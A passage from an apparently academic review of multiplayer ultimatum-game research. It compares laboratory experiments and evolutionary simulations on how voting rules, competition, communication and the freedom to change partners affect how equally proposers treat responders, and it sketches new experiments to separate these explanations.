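The experiment can't reveal favouritism, because the rules divided every offer equally among the responders. A proposer who wanted to buy one responder's vote and neglect the others couldn't. The results therefore show how much proposers give up, but not whether they want to treat responders alike. Santos and colleagues suggest next studying offers that target particular responders.

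### Do proposers understand the rule?

We can roughly estimate from the responders' thresholds what a well-informed selfish proposer would have offered. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Santos and colleagues report, the most profitable offer in groups of five is about 20% under single acceptance and 47% under unanimity. In groups of ten, it is about 16% under single acceptance and 54% under unanimity.

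Actual offers moved in the right direction, but by only 5 and 9 percentage points instead of 27 and 38. At the average offer of 35.4%, roughly 81% of individual responders would accept, but all nine would accept only about 15% of the time. These figures are approximate because the best offer under unanimity depends on the few most demanding responders. Under single acceptance, proposers offered more than was profitable. They may have been generous, or they may have underestimated the chance that at least one responder would accept.

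An earlier set of experiments supports the second explanation. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group*, Messick and colleagues (1997) had one proposer make offers to a committee of five. In their first experiment, the committee's decision rule had no effect on offers. In the second, they made the rule and its implications more obvious, but proposers still missed the most profitable offers. After a third, they concluded that proposers overlook what the rule implies and find it hard to predict other people's thinking. An offer that stays the same when the rule changes is therefore poor evidence that the proposer is acting from conviction.

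People may do better with practice. In *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011) had students in Mexico City play ten paid rounds with changing partners. Three proposers bargained with three responders over 100 points. Each proposer named an offer, the computer picked one, and each side split its points equally among its members. Because the sides were the same size, giving the responders half the points also gave everyone an equal share, which avoids the ambiguity in the online experiment.

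| Rule | Average offer | Offers of at least half | Offers below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 44 | 26% | 21% |
| Two must accept | 40 | 17% | 43% |
| One must accept | 38 | 11% | 51% |
| One proposer, one responder | 40 | 14% | 39% |

Responders voted in much the same way whatever the rule, so the differences come mainly from the proposers. When only one responder had to accept, offers fell by about three quarters of a point per round. Proposers seem to have learned that they could offer less and still be accepted, which suggests that much of their early generosity came from caution.

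The unanimity results also show why equal splits are hard to interpret. No group refused an offer of half or more, but 16% of offers between 45 and 49 failed. Half the pie was therefore the most profitable offer, so a selfish proposer who knew this would have made the same offer as a fair-minded one. When one acceptance was enough, any offer from 30 to 44 earned the proposers' side about 54 to 57 points on average.

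Some of the generosity seems to come from the proposer and not the rule. In separate sessions, 24 proposers played both the one-on-one game and the group game under majority rule. Those who offered more in one also offered more in the other. Elbittar and colleagues estimate that someone who averaged 50 points one-on-one would offer about 47 to a group, and someone who averaged 30 would offer about 37.

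Elbittar and colleagues' model predicts that the two types will move closer together in this way. But averages of ten noisy decisions would also produce this pattern, because some people who looked very generous in one game did so partly by chance. In the group game, a proposer who offered more also gave away the money of two fellow proposers, so the offer doesn't measure only that person's generosity.

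### Two groups, one of them with little power

An experiment can provide evidence on favouritism only if proposers are free to treat responders differently. *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (Feicht, Grimm and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a proposer divided 100 euros with two groups of three people. The proposer could treat the two groups differently, but not people within the same group.

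A committee of three recipients then voted. In some sessions all three came from the same group, and in others two came from one group and one from the other. Some committees needed unanimity and others needed a majority. In the table, the stronger group is the one with more committee members. Each row covers 16 proposals, and the amounts are average offers in euros.

| Committee (stronger, weaker) | Rule | Proposer | Each member of the stronger group | Each member of the weaker group | Proposals accepted |
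|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Unanimity | 27.1 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 16 |
| 2, 1 | Majority | 33.8 | 14.0 | 8.1 | 13 |
| 3, 0 | Unanimity | 34.9 | 16.3 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 3, 0 | Majority | 35.5 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 14 |

The first two rows test need most cleanly, because the committee has the same members and only the voting rule differs. Proposers treated the two groups almost equally under unanimity, when the weaker group's representative could block the deal. Under majority rule, the stronger group's two votes were enough to pass it, and offers to the weaker group fell by about a third, while the stronger group and the proposer both gained.

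By contrast, when only the stronger group voted, switching between unanimity and majority made almost no difference. Which group could block the deal mattered much more than how many members of the stronger group had to agree.

The chance of having a veto also seems to protect recipients. Kagel and Wolfe's proposers did not know which of the two recipients would vote on the offer, and they mostly treated the two alike.

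These results fit the third view well, but need does not seem to be the only motive. People in a group with no vote still got about 5 euros each, although the most common offer to them was zero. Some proposers probably felt that nobody should go home with nothing, and others may have worried that the committee would object. When all three members of the stronger group had to agree, the committees rejected three proposals that gave the weaker group nothing and two that treated the groups equally and left the proposer with little. Proposers could not easily tell which principle their committee would apply, so we can't conclude that the 5 euros reflected pure generosity.

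Under majority rule, a few proposers kept 25 euros, gave 25 euros to each of the three members of the stronger group, and gave nothing to the other responders. A proposer who only wanted votes could probably have offered less, since the average offer to that group was 14 to 16 euros. These proposers seem to have believed in equal shares, but only for themselves and the responders whose votes they sought, which is the in-group fairness described in the fourth view.

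Giving both groups a veto under unanimity led proposers to treat them equally, but it did not bring group fairness. Proposers kept more than twice as much as any recipient got, while an equal split would have given everyone about 14 euros.

### What changes when people talk first

Feicht and colleagues repeated the experiment with a five-minute online chat between the proposer and the committee. Committees then accepted every proposal. When both groups had a veto, all nine proposers kept 16 euros and gave everyone else 14, which is as close to an equal split as whole euros allow.

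Responders who were not in the chat gained much less from it. When all three members of the stronger group had to agree, the proposer's average share fell from 34.9 to 22.3 euros after a chat. More than 80% of the difference went to the stronger group, whose members ended up with 19.7 euros each. Members of the absent group gained less than 1 euro each and ended up with 6.2.

In those sessions, the proposer and the people in the chat shared almost equally among themselves. Proposers suggested a fully equal split in seven of nine chats when both groups had a veto, but in only one of nine when the weaker group was absent.

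The chat seems to have made proposers fairer to the people they were talking to. If it had reminded them of a general belief in equality, the absent group should have gained as well. The effect may also be strategic, because committee members could use the chat to announce what they would reject, and some did. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting people without a vote join the chat. The closest the experiment came to this was in the sessions where the weaker group had one member on a majority committee. The average offer to that group's members rose from 8.1 to 11.1 euros, although the proposer still didn't need their representative's vote.

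### Competition among responders

Competition reduces need further, because a proposer with several competing responders does not depend on any one of them. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) had 238 students in Zurich play 20 rounds of ultimatum games with changing partners. In some versions, the proposer made one offer to one, two or five responders, and only one responder who accepted could collect it. In another version, two proposers competed, and offers rose.

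| Responders | Average accepted offer, all rounds | Average accepted offer, last round | Where most offers lay in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 41.1% | 40 to 50% (69% of offers) |
| 2 | 25.5% | 18.8% | 15 to 25% (67% of offers) |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.8% | 5 to 15% (80% of offers) |

Most proposers ended up near the offer that earned them the most, which was half the pie with one responder and 5% with five. Offers below a quarter of the pie failed at least 80% of the time with one responder and at most half of the time with two. Responders also became less willing to refuse an offer when they expected a rival to accept it.

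The same change had a much smaller effect in Halko and Seppälä's experiment in Helsinki, where the average offer fell only from 30% of the pie with one responder to 27% with two. But each person there proposed just once under competition, while offers in Zurich took several rounds to reach their final level. The Helsinki proposers probably hadn't had time to learn how little they could offer.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even a sincerely fair-minded proposer may give less under competition, so lower offers there don't show that proposers in the two-player game share equally only because they have to. If a proposer's dislike of being ahead has weight *b* = 0.6, giving a unit to a single responder narrows the gap between them by 2 units, which is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units to the proposer. This is more than the unit given up, so the proposer shares equally even without fear of rejection.

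With two responders, giving one of them the same unit narrows the proposer's gap to that responder by 2, but the gap to the other by only 1. The model uses the average, 1.5, which is worth 0.9 to the proposer. That is less than the unit given up, so the proposer no longer gains by giving, even with unchanged preferences. The cut-off for *b* is the earlier (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it rises from 1/2 with one responder to 2/3 with two and 5/6 with five.

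Lower offers under competition could therefore come from selfishness, from fairness that the rules have made less effective, or from both. Many offers were close to the most profitable level, which suggests that selfishness was the main cause. But the game cannot show whether proposers want to treat responders equally, because they can pay only one of them.

### Majority rule in legislatures

Political scientists and economists have studied a closely related problem for decades, in which a committee divides a budget and the proposer needs only a majority. Most experiments on this problem use a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, which Agranov (2020) describes in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*. A committee of *n* members draws one at random to propose a division, which passes if *q* members, including the proposer, vote for it. If it fails, the committee draws a new proposer,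 and the budget shrinks to a fraction *δ* of its previous value.

The usual prediction assumes selfish members who ignore what happened in earlier rounds. All members have the same chances in the next round, so each can expect 1/*n* of the budget if the current proposal fails. After the loss from delay, that is worth *δ*/*n*. The proposer offers exactly this much to *q* − 1 members, gives nothing to the others and keeps

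1 − (*q* − 1) × *δ*/*n*.

With three members, a budget of 12 and no loss from delay, the split is (8,4,0) under majority rule and (4,4,4) under unanimity. A selfish proposer chose the same splits in the first example of the third view. In that example the responders had thresholds for reasons of their own, while here they hold out because refusing gives them another chance.

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from all the majority-rule experiments on this model through 2018. The most common outcome was a coalition with just enough members to pass the proposal, and proposers demanded more for themselves than other members did. With experience, players moved closer to the prediction for selfish players. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in three-person committees. According to Agranov's summary,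 proposers mostly paid one partner under majority rule and everyone under unanimity.

Equal treatment depends heavily on the voting rule here too. An excluded member might become the next proposer if the deal fails, which gives the current proposer some reason to be careful, but exclusion is still the norm.

Partners do better than the model predicts, however. Agranov reports that proposers keep more than anyone else but much less than they could in theory, even after playing many times. Proposers may be acting out of fairness towards their coalition partners, as in the even splits that Funaki and colleagues and Tremewan and Vanberg observed. But selfish proposers also have a reason to ask for less. Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal fails, players retaliate against the person who made it and those who supported it, so a proposer who asks for too much risks being left out next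 time.

Communication has opposite effects under majority rule and unanimity. Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees send messages before the proposal. Under majority rule, most messages were private, and members competed for a place in the coalition by saying how little they would accept. Proposers then kept more. Under unanimity, most messages were public and dealt with fairness and equality, and the divisions became more equal.

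Members could have appealed to fairness under either rule, but they did so mainly when everyone had a veto. This may be because under majority rule, a member who insists on equal shares is easy to replace with one who will accept less. The pattern suggests that convictions about equality have the most influence when the rules already protect everyone.

Leaving a member out is arguably not always unfair. If the proposer picks partners at random, everybody has the same chance of being included, and a proposer might sincerely think that this is enough. This argument is somewhat convincing for these symmetrical games, but less so for Grimm's experiment, where proposers neglected a particular group because it had no votes.

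### When nobody can refuse

Any equality that remains in a dictator game must come from something other than the fear of rejection.

Tremewan's division task in Frankfurt was a dictator game with two recipients, who had no veto. When both recipients had the same group status, they received 2.3 to 2.5 of 12 tokens each, almost as much as Halko and Seppälä's responders, who had a veto and received 2.64 of 12 euros.

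This comparison is rough because the Frankfurt students were dividing half as much money and the group tasks beforehand may have influenced them. Still, need does not easily explain gifts of this size. The two recipients together got about 40% of the pie, while a single recipient in the two-player dictator game gets about 31% on average. Proposers seem to give more in total when there are more recipients, but not enough to keep each recipient's share the same.

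Equal treatment was easily disrupted, since a shared taste in paintings was enough to make students favour one recipient over the other on average. The averages don't show how often students treated the two recipients alike.

Recipients without a vote receive much less when someone else has one. The table shows their average share as a percentage of an equal share.

| Game | Who can refuse | Share of an equal split |
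|---|---|---|
| Tremewan, both recipients outsiders | Nobody | 57% |
| Feicht and colleagues, committee from one group | The other group | 35 to 38% |
| Güth and van Damme, division visible | The other recipient | About 25% |
| Güth and van Damme, dummy's share hidden | The other recipient | About 13% |

A possible explanation is that proposers are willing to give up only a limited amount, and offer it first to the people who could refuse. If so, giving one responder a veto would leave the other recipient worse off than if neither had one. But the games also differ in stakes, subjects and number of players, so researchers would have to run all these versions with the same population to be confident of the pattern.

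### An experiment with known votes

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that we don't know what proposers expected responders to do. An experimenter could remove this difficulty by having a computer vote on behalf of two real recipients. With a pie of 12 units, the computer would draw a separate threshold for each recipient, with every value between 0 and 3 equally likely. The proposer would know this and could see the exact chance that any split would pass.

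Each proposer would make a targeted offer under one of three rules: both responders must accept, one acceptance is enough, or the responders have no vote. The table shows the offers expected from proposers with different motives, with the proposer's share first.

| Motive | Both votes necessary | One vote enough | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | (6,3,3) | (9,3,0) | (12,0,0) |
| Money, but recipients must get equal amounts | (6,3,3) | (8,2,2) | (12,0,0) |
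| Equal shares with anyone whose vote is necessary | (4,4,4) | (6,6,0) | (12,0,0) |
| Equal shares for everyone | (4,4,4) | (4,4,4) | (4,4,4) |

The middle column is the most informative because all four motives lead to different splits. A proposer who cares only about money gives one recipient 3 units, which guarantees that recipient's vote, and keeps 9. One who insists on treating the recipients alike does best by offering 2 to each. That split passes 89% of the time and earns 7.1 units on average, so this proposer gives up about 2 units to treat them equally. The experimenter could vary this loss by changing the thresholds, to see how many people stop treating the recipients equally as it grows.

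If a computer cast the votes, proposers would not have to guess whether an offer would pass, but they also could not offend anyone. Other groups should therefore play with human responders, and their proposers should state how likely they think each offer is to pass. If proposers treat people equally when human responders vote but not when a computer does, the likely reason would be their expectations about what will pass or their wish to avoid a confrontation.

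This would not need a very large sample. About 9% of the proposals in Vienna gave the two responders different amounts. If the true share is 10% when both votes are necessary and 30% when one is enough, about 62 proposers under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

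## Third question: can equality among responders arise without a preference for it?

It is hard to separate a proposer's belief in equal treatment from the need for votes in experiments. In computer simulations, researchers can rule out the belief by programming players without any concern for other people's payoffs. If equal offers still become common, something else must have produced them.

Such a result would show only that a theory does not have to assume a preference for equality from the start. Real people may still have one, and may have acquired it because people who treated others equally did well.

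### How the simulations work

Each simulated player has an offer to make as proposer and an acceptance threshold to apply as responder. The players do not work out the best move. They play many games in both roles, add up their payoffs and sometimes copy someone else, usually someone who has earned more. In most of the models below, player *i* copies player *j* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ))),

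where *F* is a player's total payoff and *β*, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly success influences copying. If *j* has earned one whole pie more than *i*, the probability is 73% with *β* = 1 and 52% with *β* = 0.1. With *β* = 0 it is always 50%, so strategies spread by chance alone.

Players also make small mistakes when they copy, so an offer of 0.30 may become 0.31. These errors create new strategies, and the ones that earn more tend to spread. A population can therefore come to make generous offers even though none of its players wanted to be generous.

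### One offer for all responders

In *Evolutionary dynamics of group fairness*, Santos, Santos and colleagues (2015) applied this method to the uniform-offer game described earlier, in which the *N* − 1 responders share a total offer of *p* equally. A responder with threshold *q* accepts if *p* ≥ *q*, and the proposal passes if at least *M* responders accept.

Stricter acceptance rules raised offers considerably in this model. Errors in copying, or in judging how well others were doing, could raise them further.

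One reason is that thresholds always vary a little. Under a single-acceptance rule, an offer has to satisfy only the least demanding responder, while under unanimity it has to satisfy the most demanding one. Suppose four responders have thresholds drawn uniformly between 0 and 20% of the pie. A total offer of 5% then passes about two times in three under single acceptance, but almost never under unanimity. Errors probably contribute by keeping the thresholds spread out.

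The rule also affects whether demanding responders can survive. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games*, simplified the model so that players offer either 0.5 or 0.1 of the pie, and demand one of the same two amounts. Take groups of three, and let a proportion *x* of the population offer and demand 0.5 while everyone else offers and demands 0.1. All responders accept the high offer. Under unanimity, the low offer passes only if both responders are undemanding, so it earns a proposer 0.9(1 − *x*)² on average, compared with 0.5 from the high offer. Demanding responders also lose a little money by refusing. Over both roles, the high strategy earns more if

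(1 − *x*)² < 0.5,

so it spreads once more than 29% of players use it. Under single acceptance, it takes two demanding responders to stop a low offer. The condition becomes *x*² − 0.1*x* > 0.4, and the high strategy needs 68% of the population before it can spread.

| Players in a group | Share needed under single acceptance | Share needed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |

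High offers are less stable when some players offer 0.5 but demand only 0.1. As in the model of in-group fairness, such players can become common by chance, and low offers then become profitable again. In the 2019 version by Santos and colleagues, with groups of ten and a high offer of 0.6, almost everyone made and accepted low offers under lenient acceptance rules. High offers became much more common only when at least eight of the nine responders had to accept.

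Under the strategy of offering and demanding 0.6, the proposer keeps 40% of the pie and each of the nine responders gets 6.7%. Santos and colleagues call this strategy "pro-social", but it is far from group fairness. The model cannot explain equality among responders, because its rules guarantee them equal shares. It explains only why selfish proposers might give up more of the pie when more people have to agree.

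### Who meets whom, and who proposes

In the simplest simulations, any player can meet any other. *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2017) instead places the players in a network, where each player forms a group with his or her neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group. A player with three neighbours therefore plays in four groups.

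The structural power of one player over another is the proportion of the second player's groups that also include the first. If a player's three neighbours do not know one another, each neighbour appears in two of the player's four groups, which gives a structural power of 50%. If they all know one another, each appears in all four groups.

Offers and thresholds were higher in networks with more structural power. To check that this was not due to some other feature of the networks, Santos and colleagues began with a ring in which no two neighbours of the same player were connected, and gradually rewired it at random. The number of closed triangles stayed close to zero, but structural power fell, and so did offers and thresholds.

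A likely reason is that a demanding responder who meets the same greedy proposer in most of the proposer's groups can help block many of that proposer's offers. If the proposer has different partners in every group, blocking the offers takes different demanding responders each time. Structural power is also higher in real networks than in random ones of the same size and density: 0.14 compared with 0.05 in a Facebook sample, and 0.41 compared with 0.17 among physicists who co-author papers on general relativity.

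The choice of proposer matters too. In *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, a player with *k* neighbours becomes the proposer with probability proportional to e^(*αk*). With *α* = −2, someone with four neighbours is about seven times as likely to propose as someone with five. Offers and average earnings were both highest when poorly connected players usually proposed.

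A simple example suggests why. Suppose two well-connected players know each other, and everyone else knows only one of the two. If the poorly connected players propose and make generous offers, the well-connected player they know earns a lot. The other well-connected player is then likely to copy that player, and generosity can spread from one neighbourhood to the next. If the well-connected players propose instead, they keep most of each pie, and their neighbours earn something only by accepting small offers.

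When well-connected players did most of the proposing, a stricter voting rule reduced their advantage but did not remove it. They earned about five times as much per game as poorly connected players if a tenth of the responders had to accept, and about three times as much if nine tenths did.

This model also compares a responder's threshold with the individual share, *p*/(*N* − 1), rather than the total offer. In a group of five, a responder who demands 10% of the pie would accept a total offer of 20% in the 2015 model but refuse it here, because the individual share is only 5%. Stricter rules raised offers in both models, so that result does not seem to depend on which amount responders judge.

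### Two offers, and partners who can leave

Takesue and colleagues let proposers treat two responders differently. Their simulation has 1,000 players, each with 20 neighbours at the start. Every player has a type, a number between 0 and 1 that has no direct effect on payoffs. The numbers form a circle, so types 0.95 and 0.05 are only 0.1 apart, and no type is more central than another.

A strategy has three parts: an offer *p*_A to the responder whose type is closer to the proposer's, an offer *p*_B to the other responder, and an acceptance threshold *q*. In each game, one of three players proposes under the single-acceptance rule. Suppose a proposer with type 0.10 offers 4 units of a 12-unit pie to a responder with type 0.15 and 1 unit to a responder with type 0.60. If both responders demand at least 3, the first accepts and the second refuses. The deal passes because one acceptance is enough,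 so the proposer keeps 7 and the second responder gets 1 despite refusing.

In the simulation, responders look only at their own offers, so they cannot envy one another or vote to help one another.

With probability 1 − *w*, two neighbours compare their success. Each plays as many games as he or she has neighbours, with two of those neighbours drawn at random each time. Payoffs add up over the games, so a player with more neighbours plays more often and usually earns more. One of the two players being compared then copies the other's strategy and type, with small errors.

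With probability *w*, a player changes partners. The player again plays one game per neighbour, finds the game that paid the least, and replaces the other two players in it with two chosen at random.

The results changed in stages as *w* increased. The table describes the stages and illustrates them with splits of a 12-unit pie, which are not exact results.

| How often players change partners | Offers to the two responders | Proposer's share | Illustration |
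|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Much higher for the similar responder | Large | (8,4,0) |
| More often | Close to equal | Still large | (8,2,2) |
| Very often | Equal | About a third | (4,4,4) |

When players rarely changed partners, proposers favoured the similar responder, whose vote was enough to pass the offer. Players probably favoured similar types because they copied types and strategies together. A player with a similar type was therefore likely to have a similar strategy, and money given to that player helped the strategy spread.

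As players changed partners more often, *p*_A fell and *p*_B rose. Takesue and colleagues counted the proposals in which only one of the two offers was acceptable. With *β* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the acceptable offer went to the favoured responder 13.7 times as often as to the other. With *w* = 0.4, it went to the favoured responder only 1.8 times as often. The favoured responder's vote had lost most of its extra importance, so proposers could treat the two more equally while keeping the same share for themselves.

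These ratios describe the change better than they explain it, because a higher *p*_B makes the second responder more likely to accept and so lowers the ratio, whatever caused *p*_B to rise. Explaining the change requires looking at what proposers lose when a neglected responder leaves.

### Why leaving can replace a veto

Under single acceptance, a neglected responder cannot stop a deal that the favoured one accepts. But a game that pays the neglected responder nothing is likely to be that player's worst, so the proposer is likely to lose a neighbour. Moving 2 units from the favoured responder to the neglected one does not directly reduce the proposer's payoff if the deal still passes, and it makes the neglected responder less likely to leave. Equal offers can therefore spread before proposers give up any of their own share.

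The proposer's share starts to fall when players change partners often enough. Suppose everyone proposes (8,2,2). A player who proposes a third of the time earns (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 units per game. Someone who switched to (4,4,4) would average only 2.67 units and would need 30 neighbours instead of 20 to earn the same total. But copying errors change strategies in small steps, so offers can rise gradually. A player who gives each responder an extra 0.05 units loses less than 1% of their earnings per game, while one additional neighbour brings 5% more games.

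Offers stop rising near equal shares. Once the responders together get more than two thirds of the pie, a player earns less by proposing than by responding, and their worst game is probably one in which they proposed. More generous offers then no longer keep responders from leaving. With very frequent switching, though, proposers in the simulation ended up with slightly less than the responders.

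Unanimity removes favouritism in a different way, because uneven offers make a deal more likely to fail, as the earlier calculation showed. Takesue and colleagues found no favouritism between responders when both had to accept, but group fairness, in which responders are also equal to the proposer, still appeared only when players changed partners often enough.

More demanding responders did not bring this about. At low values of *w*, more switching lowered responders' thresholds, because a failed proposal leaves everyone with nothing and all three players are likely to lose their ties. Thresholds later rose along with offers, but by then they had little effect on how many neighbours a player had. Players who offered more had more neighbours throughout. Proposers who offer too little here lose partners even when nobody refuses, whereas under a veto they raise offers because responders might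 refuse.

The result depends on generous players being able to play with their extra neighbours. When Takesue and colleagues limited the number of games a player could play at each step, offers became less equal, although frequent switching could make up for this. Without switching, proposers favoured similar responders at every intensity of selection. Very weak selection raised the offer to the similar responder above 30% of the pie, but the other responder always got less. Weak selection can explain fairness between two players, but here the explanation does not extend to three.

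### Other simulated players

*Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the same patterns appear when players learn from their own experience. Players followed the Roth–Erev rule, which makes them more likely to repeat a strategy the more it has earned, and offers were again uniform. Offers were lower in larger groups when one acceptance was enough, and higher when every responder had to accept. Responders' thresholds rose with group size, probably because each responder's share was so small that they gained little from learning to accept low offers.

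*Dynamics of Fairness in Groups of Autonomous Learning Agents* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) reports that stricter voting rules still raised offers when players started with biased strategies, when the group divided the payoff differently, and over a wide range of error and forgetting rates. The effect of the voting rule is therefore one of the more robust findings in these models.

In 2019, Santos and colleagues added artificial players that always offered and demanded 0.6 of the pie. In a population of 100, where groups of ten needed five acceptances, ten of these players were enough to raise the long-run share of the high strategy above 80%. The artificial players gave others a strategy to copy and made low offers more likely to fail. Each player who copied them became another demanding responder, so the two effects reinforced each other.

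But demanding responders do not always help. In *Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games Through Moderate Responder Selection*, Santos and Bloembergen simulated groups of proposers bargaining with groups of responders, and varied which responders took part. Selecting moderately demanding responders produced the fairest results. Selecting the least demanding left offers low, while selecting the most demanding led to so many refusals that everyone earned less.

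In the market of Krakovská and colleagues, proposers had to compete for responders. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) returned to two-player deals in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, where the same two players stay together for many rounds. The proposer offers either half the pie or very little, and the responder demands one or the other. In a single round, low offers and low demands are evolutionarily stable, but equal shares are not.

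When the game is repeated, each player can react to what the other did in the previous round. Suppose a proposer offers whatever the responder demanded in the previous round, and the responder always demands half. A responder who demanded less would get less from the next round on, and a proposer who offered less would get nothing, so neither gains by changing alone. Mandal and colleagues found that this combination can sustain fair offers when the relationship is long enough. In shorter relationships, fair offers survive when both players follow what the other did last.

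### Staying together and being free to leave

Changing partners leads to equality in one model and keeping the same partner does so in another because a dissatisfied responder has different options in each. In the repeated two-player game, refusing an offer stops the deal, and staying together gives the proposer a chance to learn from the refusal. In the game of Takesue and colleagues, the neglected responder's refusal achieves nothing on its own, so the responder can penalize the proposer only by leaving.

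A laboratory experiment supports the first part of this explanation. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), groups of 24 proposers and 24 responders played two-player ultimatum games with several partners at once. In most sessions, the computer reshuffled everyone's partners after each of the first 30 rounds and then kept them fixed.

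The six most demanding responders in each group earned less than the others while partners changed. Once partners stayed the same, they earned more, because proposers who kept meeting them raised their offers. When these six had seven partners each instead of the usual three or four, the average offer reached 47.9% of the pie. Everyone played the two stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement within a session. It does not explain why offers also depended on where the demanding responders were in the network.

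Reshuffling in this experiment differed from leaving because responders could not choose to avoid a greedy proposer, and proposers lost partners however generous they had been. The lower offers under reshuffling are therefore compatible with the simulation by Takesue and colleagues but do not support it. Each responder could also block their own deal, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a responder whose vote is unnecessary.

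### What the simulations assume

The weakest assumption is probably that people copy whoever earns more. Han and colleagues found that more than 90% of proposers made offers close to the one that would have earned them the most in the previous round, given their partners' demands. They were responding to their own partners, not imitating successful neighbours.

The answer could depend on whether players copy others or choose offers based on their own earnings. Under single acceptance, a proposer who maximises only the current round's earnings pays the less demanding responder and gives the other nothing, even if that responder will leave afterwards. Copying can favour equal offers without anyone thinking about the future, because players who keep more partners earn larger totals and others imitate them. Real proposers would have to anticipate the loss of partners or learn about it from experience.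 *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, a study of two-player games, likewise warns that players who respond optimally or learn from their own payoffs may behave differently from those who copy. Takesue and colleagues recommend testing their results with another learning rule.

The rule for leaving is also fixed. Players always leave after their worst game, whether or not leaving makes them better off, and finding new partners does not reduce their payoffs. They also break off contact with the other responder, who may have done nothing wrong. The rule does not refer to equality, so equality does arise here without a preference for it. But because players always react to their lowest payoff, the rule protects whoever gets the least. A more convincing model would let the tendency to leave evolve along with the offers, and would reduce the payoffs of players who leave.

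Similarity tags are another simplification. If proposers could not recognise similar players, they could still neglect a different responder in each game. Everybody would then receive about the same over many games, so a comparison of average payoffs would miss the inequality within each game. Also, unlike real people, players in the simulation take on someone's background when they copy that person's bargaining habits. The simulation therefore offers a possible reason for favouring similar people, but it is weak evidence about actual group loyalty.

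Studies of people offer some indirect evidence. Takesue and colleagues point out that anthropologists have reported communities cutting ties with members who break their norms. The online experiment by Santos and colleagues supports the claimed effect of stricter voting rules, but it did not allow targeted offers or changes of partner. The claim that leaving can protect a responder whose vote is not needed therefore still rests mainly on one simulation.

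### An experiment that would separate leaving from voting

An experimenter could independently vary the voting rule and responders' right to leave. Each proposer would start with six possible responders and, each round, offer two of them separate shares of 12 units. In half of the sessions both responders would have to accept, and in the other half one acceptance would be enough. In some sessions, a responder could permanently leave the proposer after any round and join another. Proposers with fewer than two responders would sit out and earn nothing.

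| Explanation | One vote enough, no leaving | One vote enough, leaving allowed | Both votes needed, no leaving | Both votes needed, leaving allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only votes matter | Favouritism | Favouritism | Equal responders | Equal responders |
| Leaving can replace a veto | Favouritism | Equal responders, and a smaller share for the proposer | Equal responders | Equal responders, and a smaller share for the proposer |
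| Proposers believe in equal treatment | Equal responders | Equal responders | Equal responders | Equal responders |

The second column of results is the most informative, because a neglected responder in that condition can punish the proposer only by leaving. The experimenter should add sessions in which a computer moves responders at random, as often as responders in the other sessions choose to leave. If offers became equal in these sessions too, the cause would be the change of partners rather than the threat of losing them. In some sessions but not others, participants should also see other proposers' earnings and how many responders those proposers have kept, which would show whether equal offers spread by copying.

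A last version would give the two powers to different people. Responder A would have the only vote, and responder B could only leave. A selfish proposer would have to pay A in every round, but would have a reason to pay B only while more rounds remained. If B's share stayed close to A's for most of the session and then fell sharply in the announced final round, the proposer had been paying B to stay.
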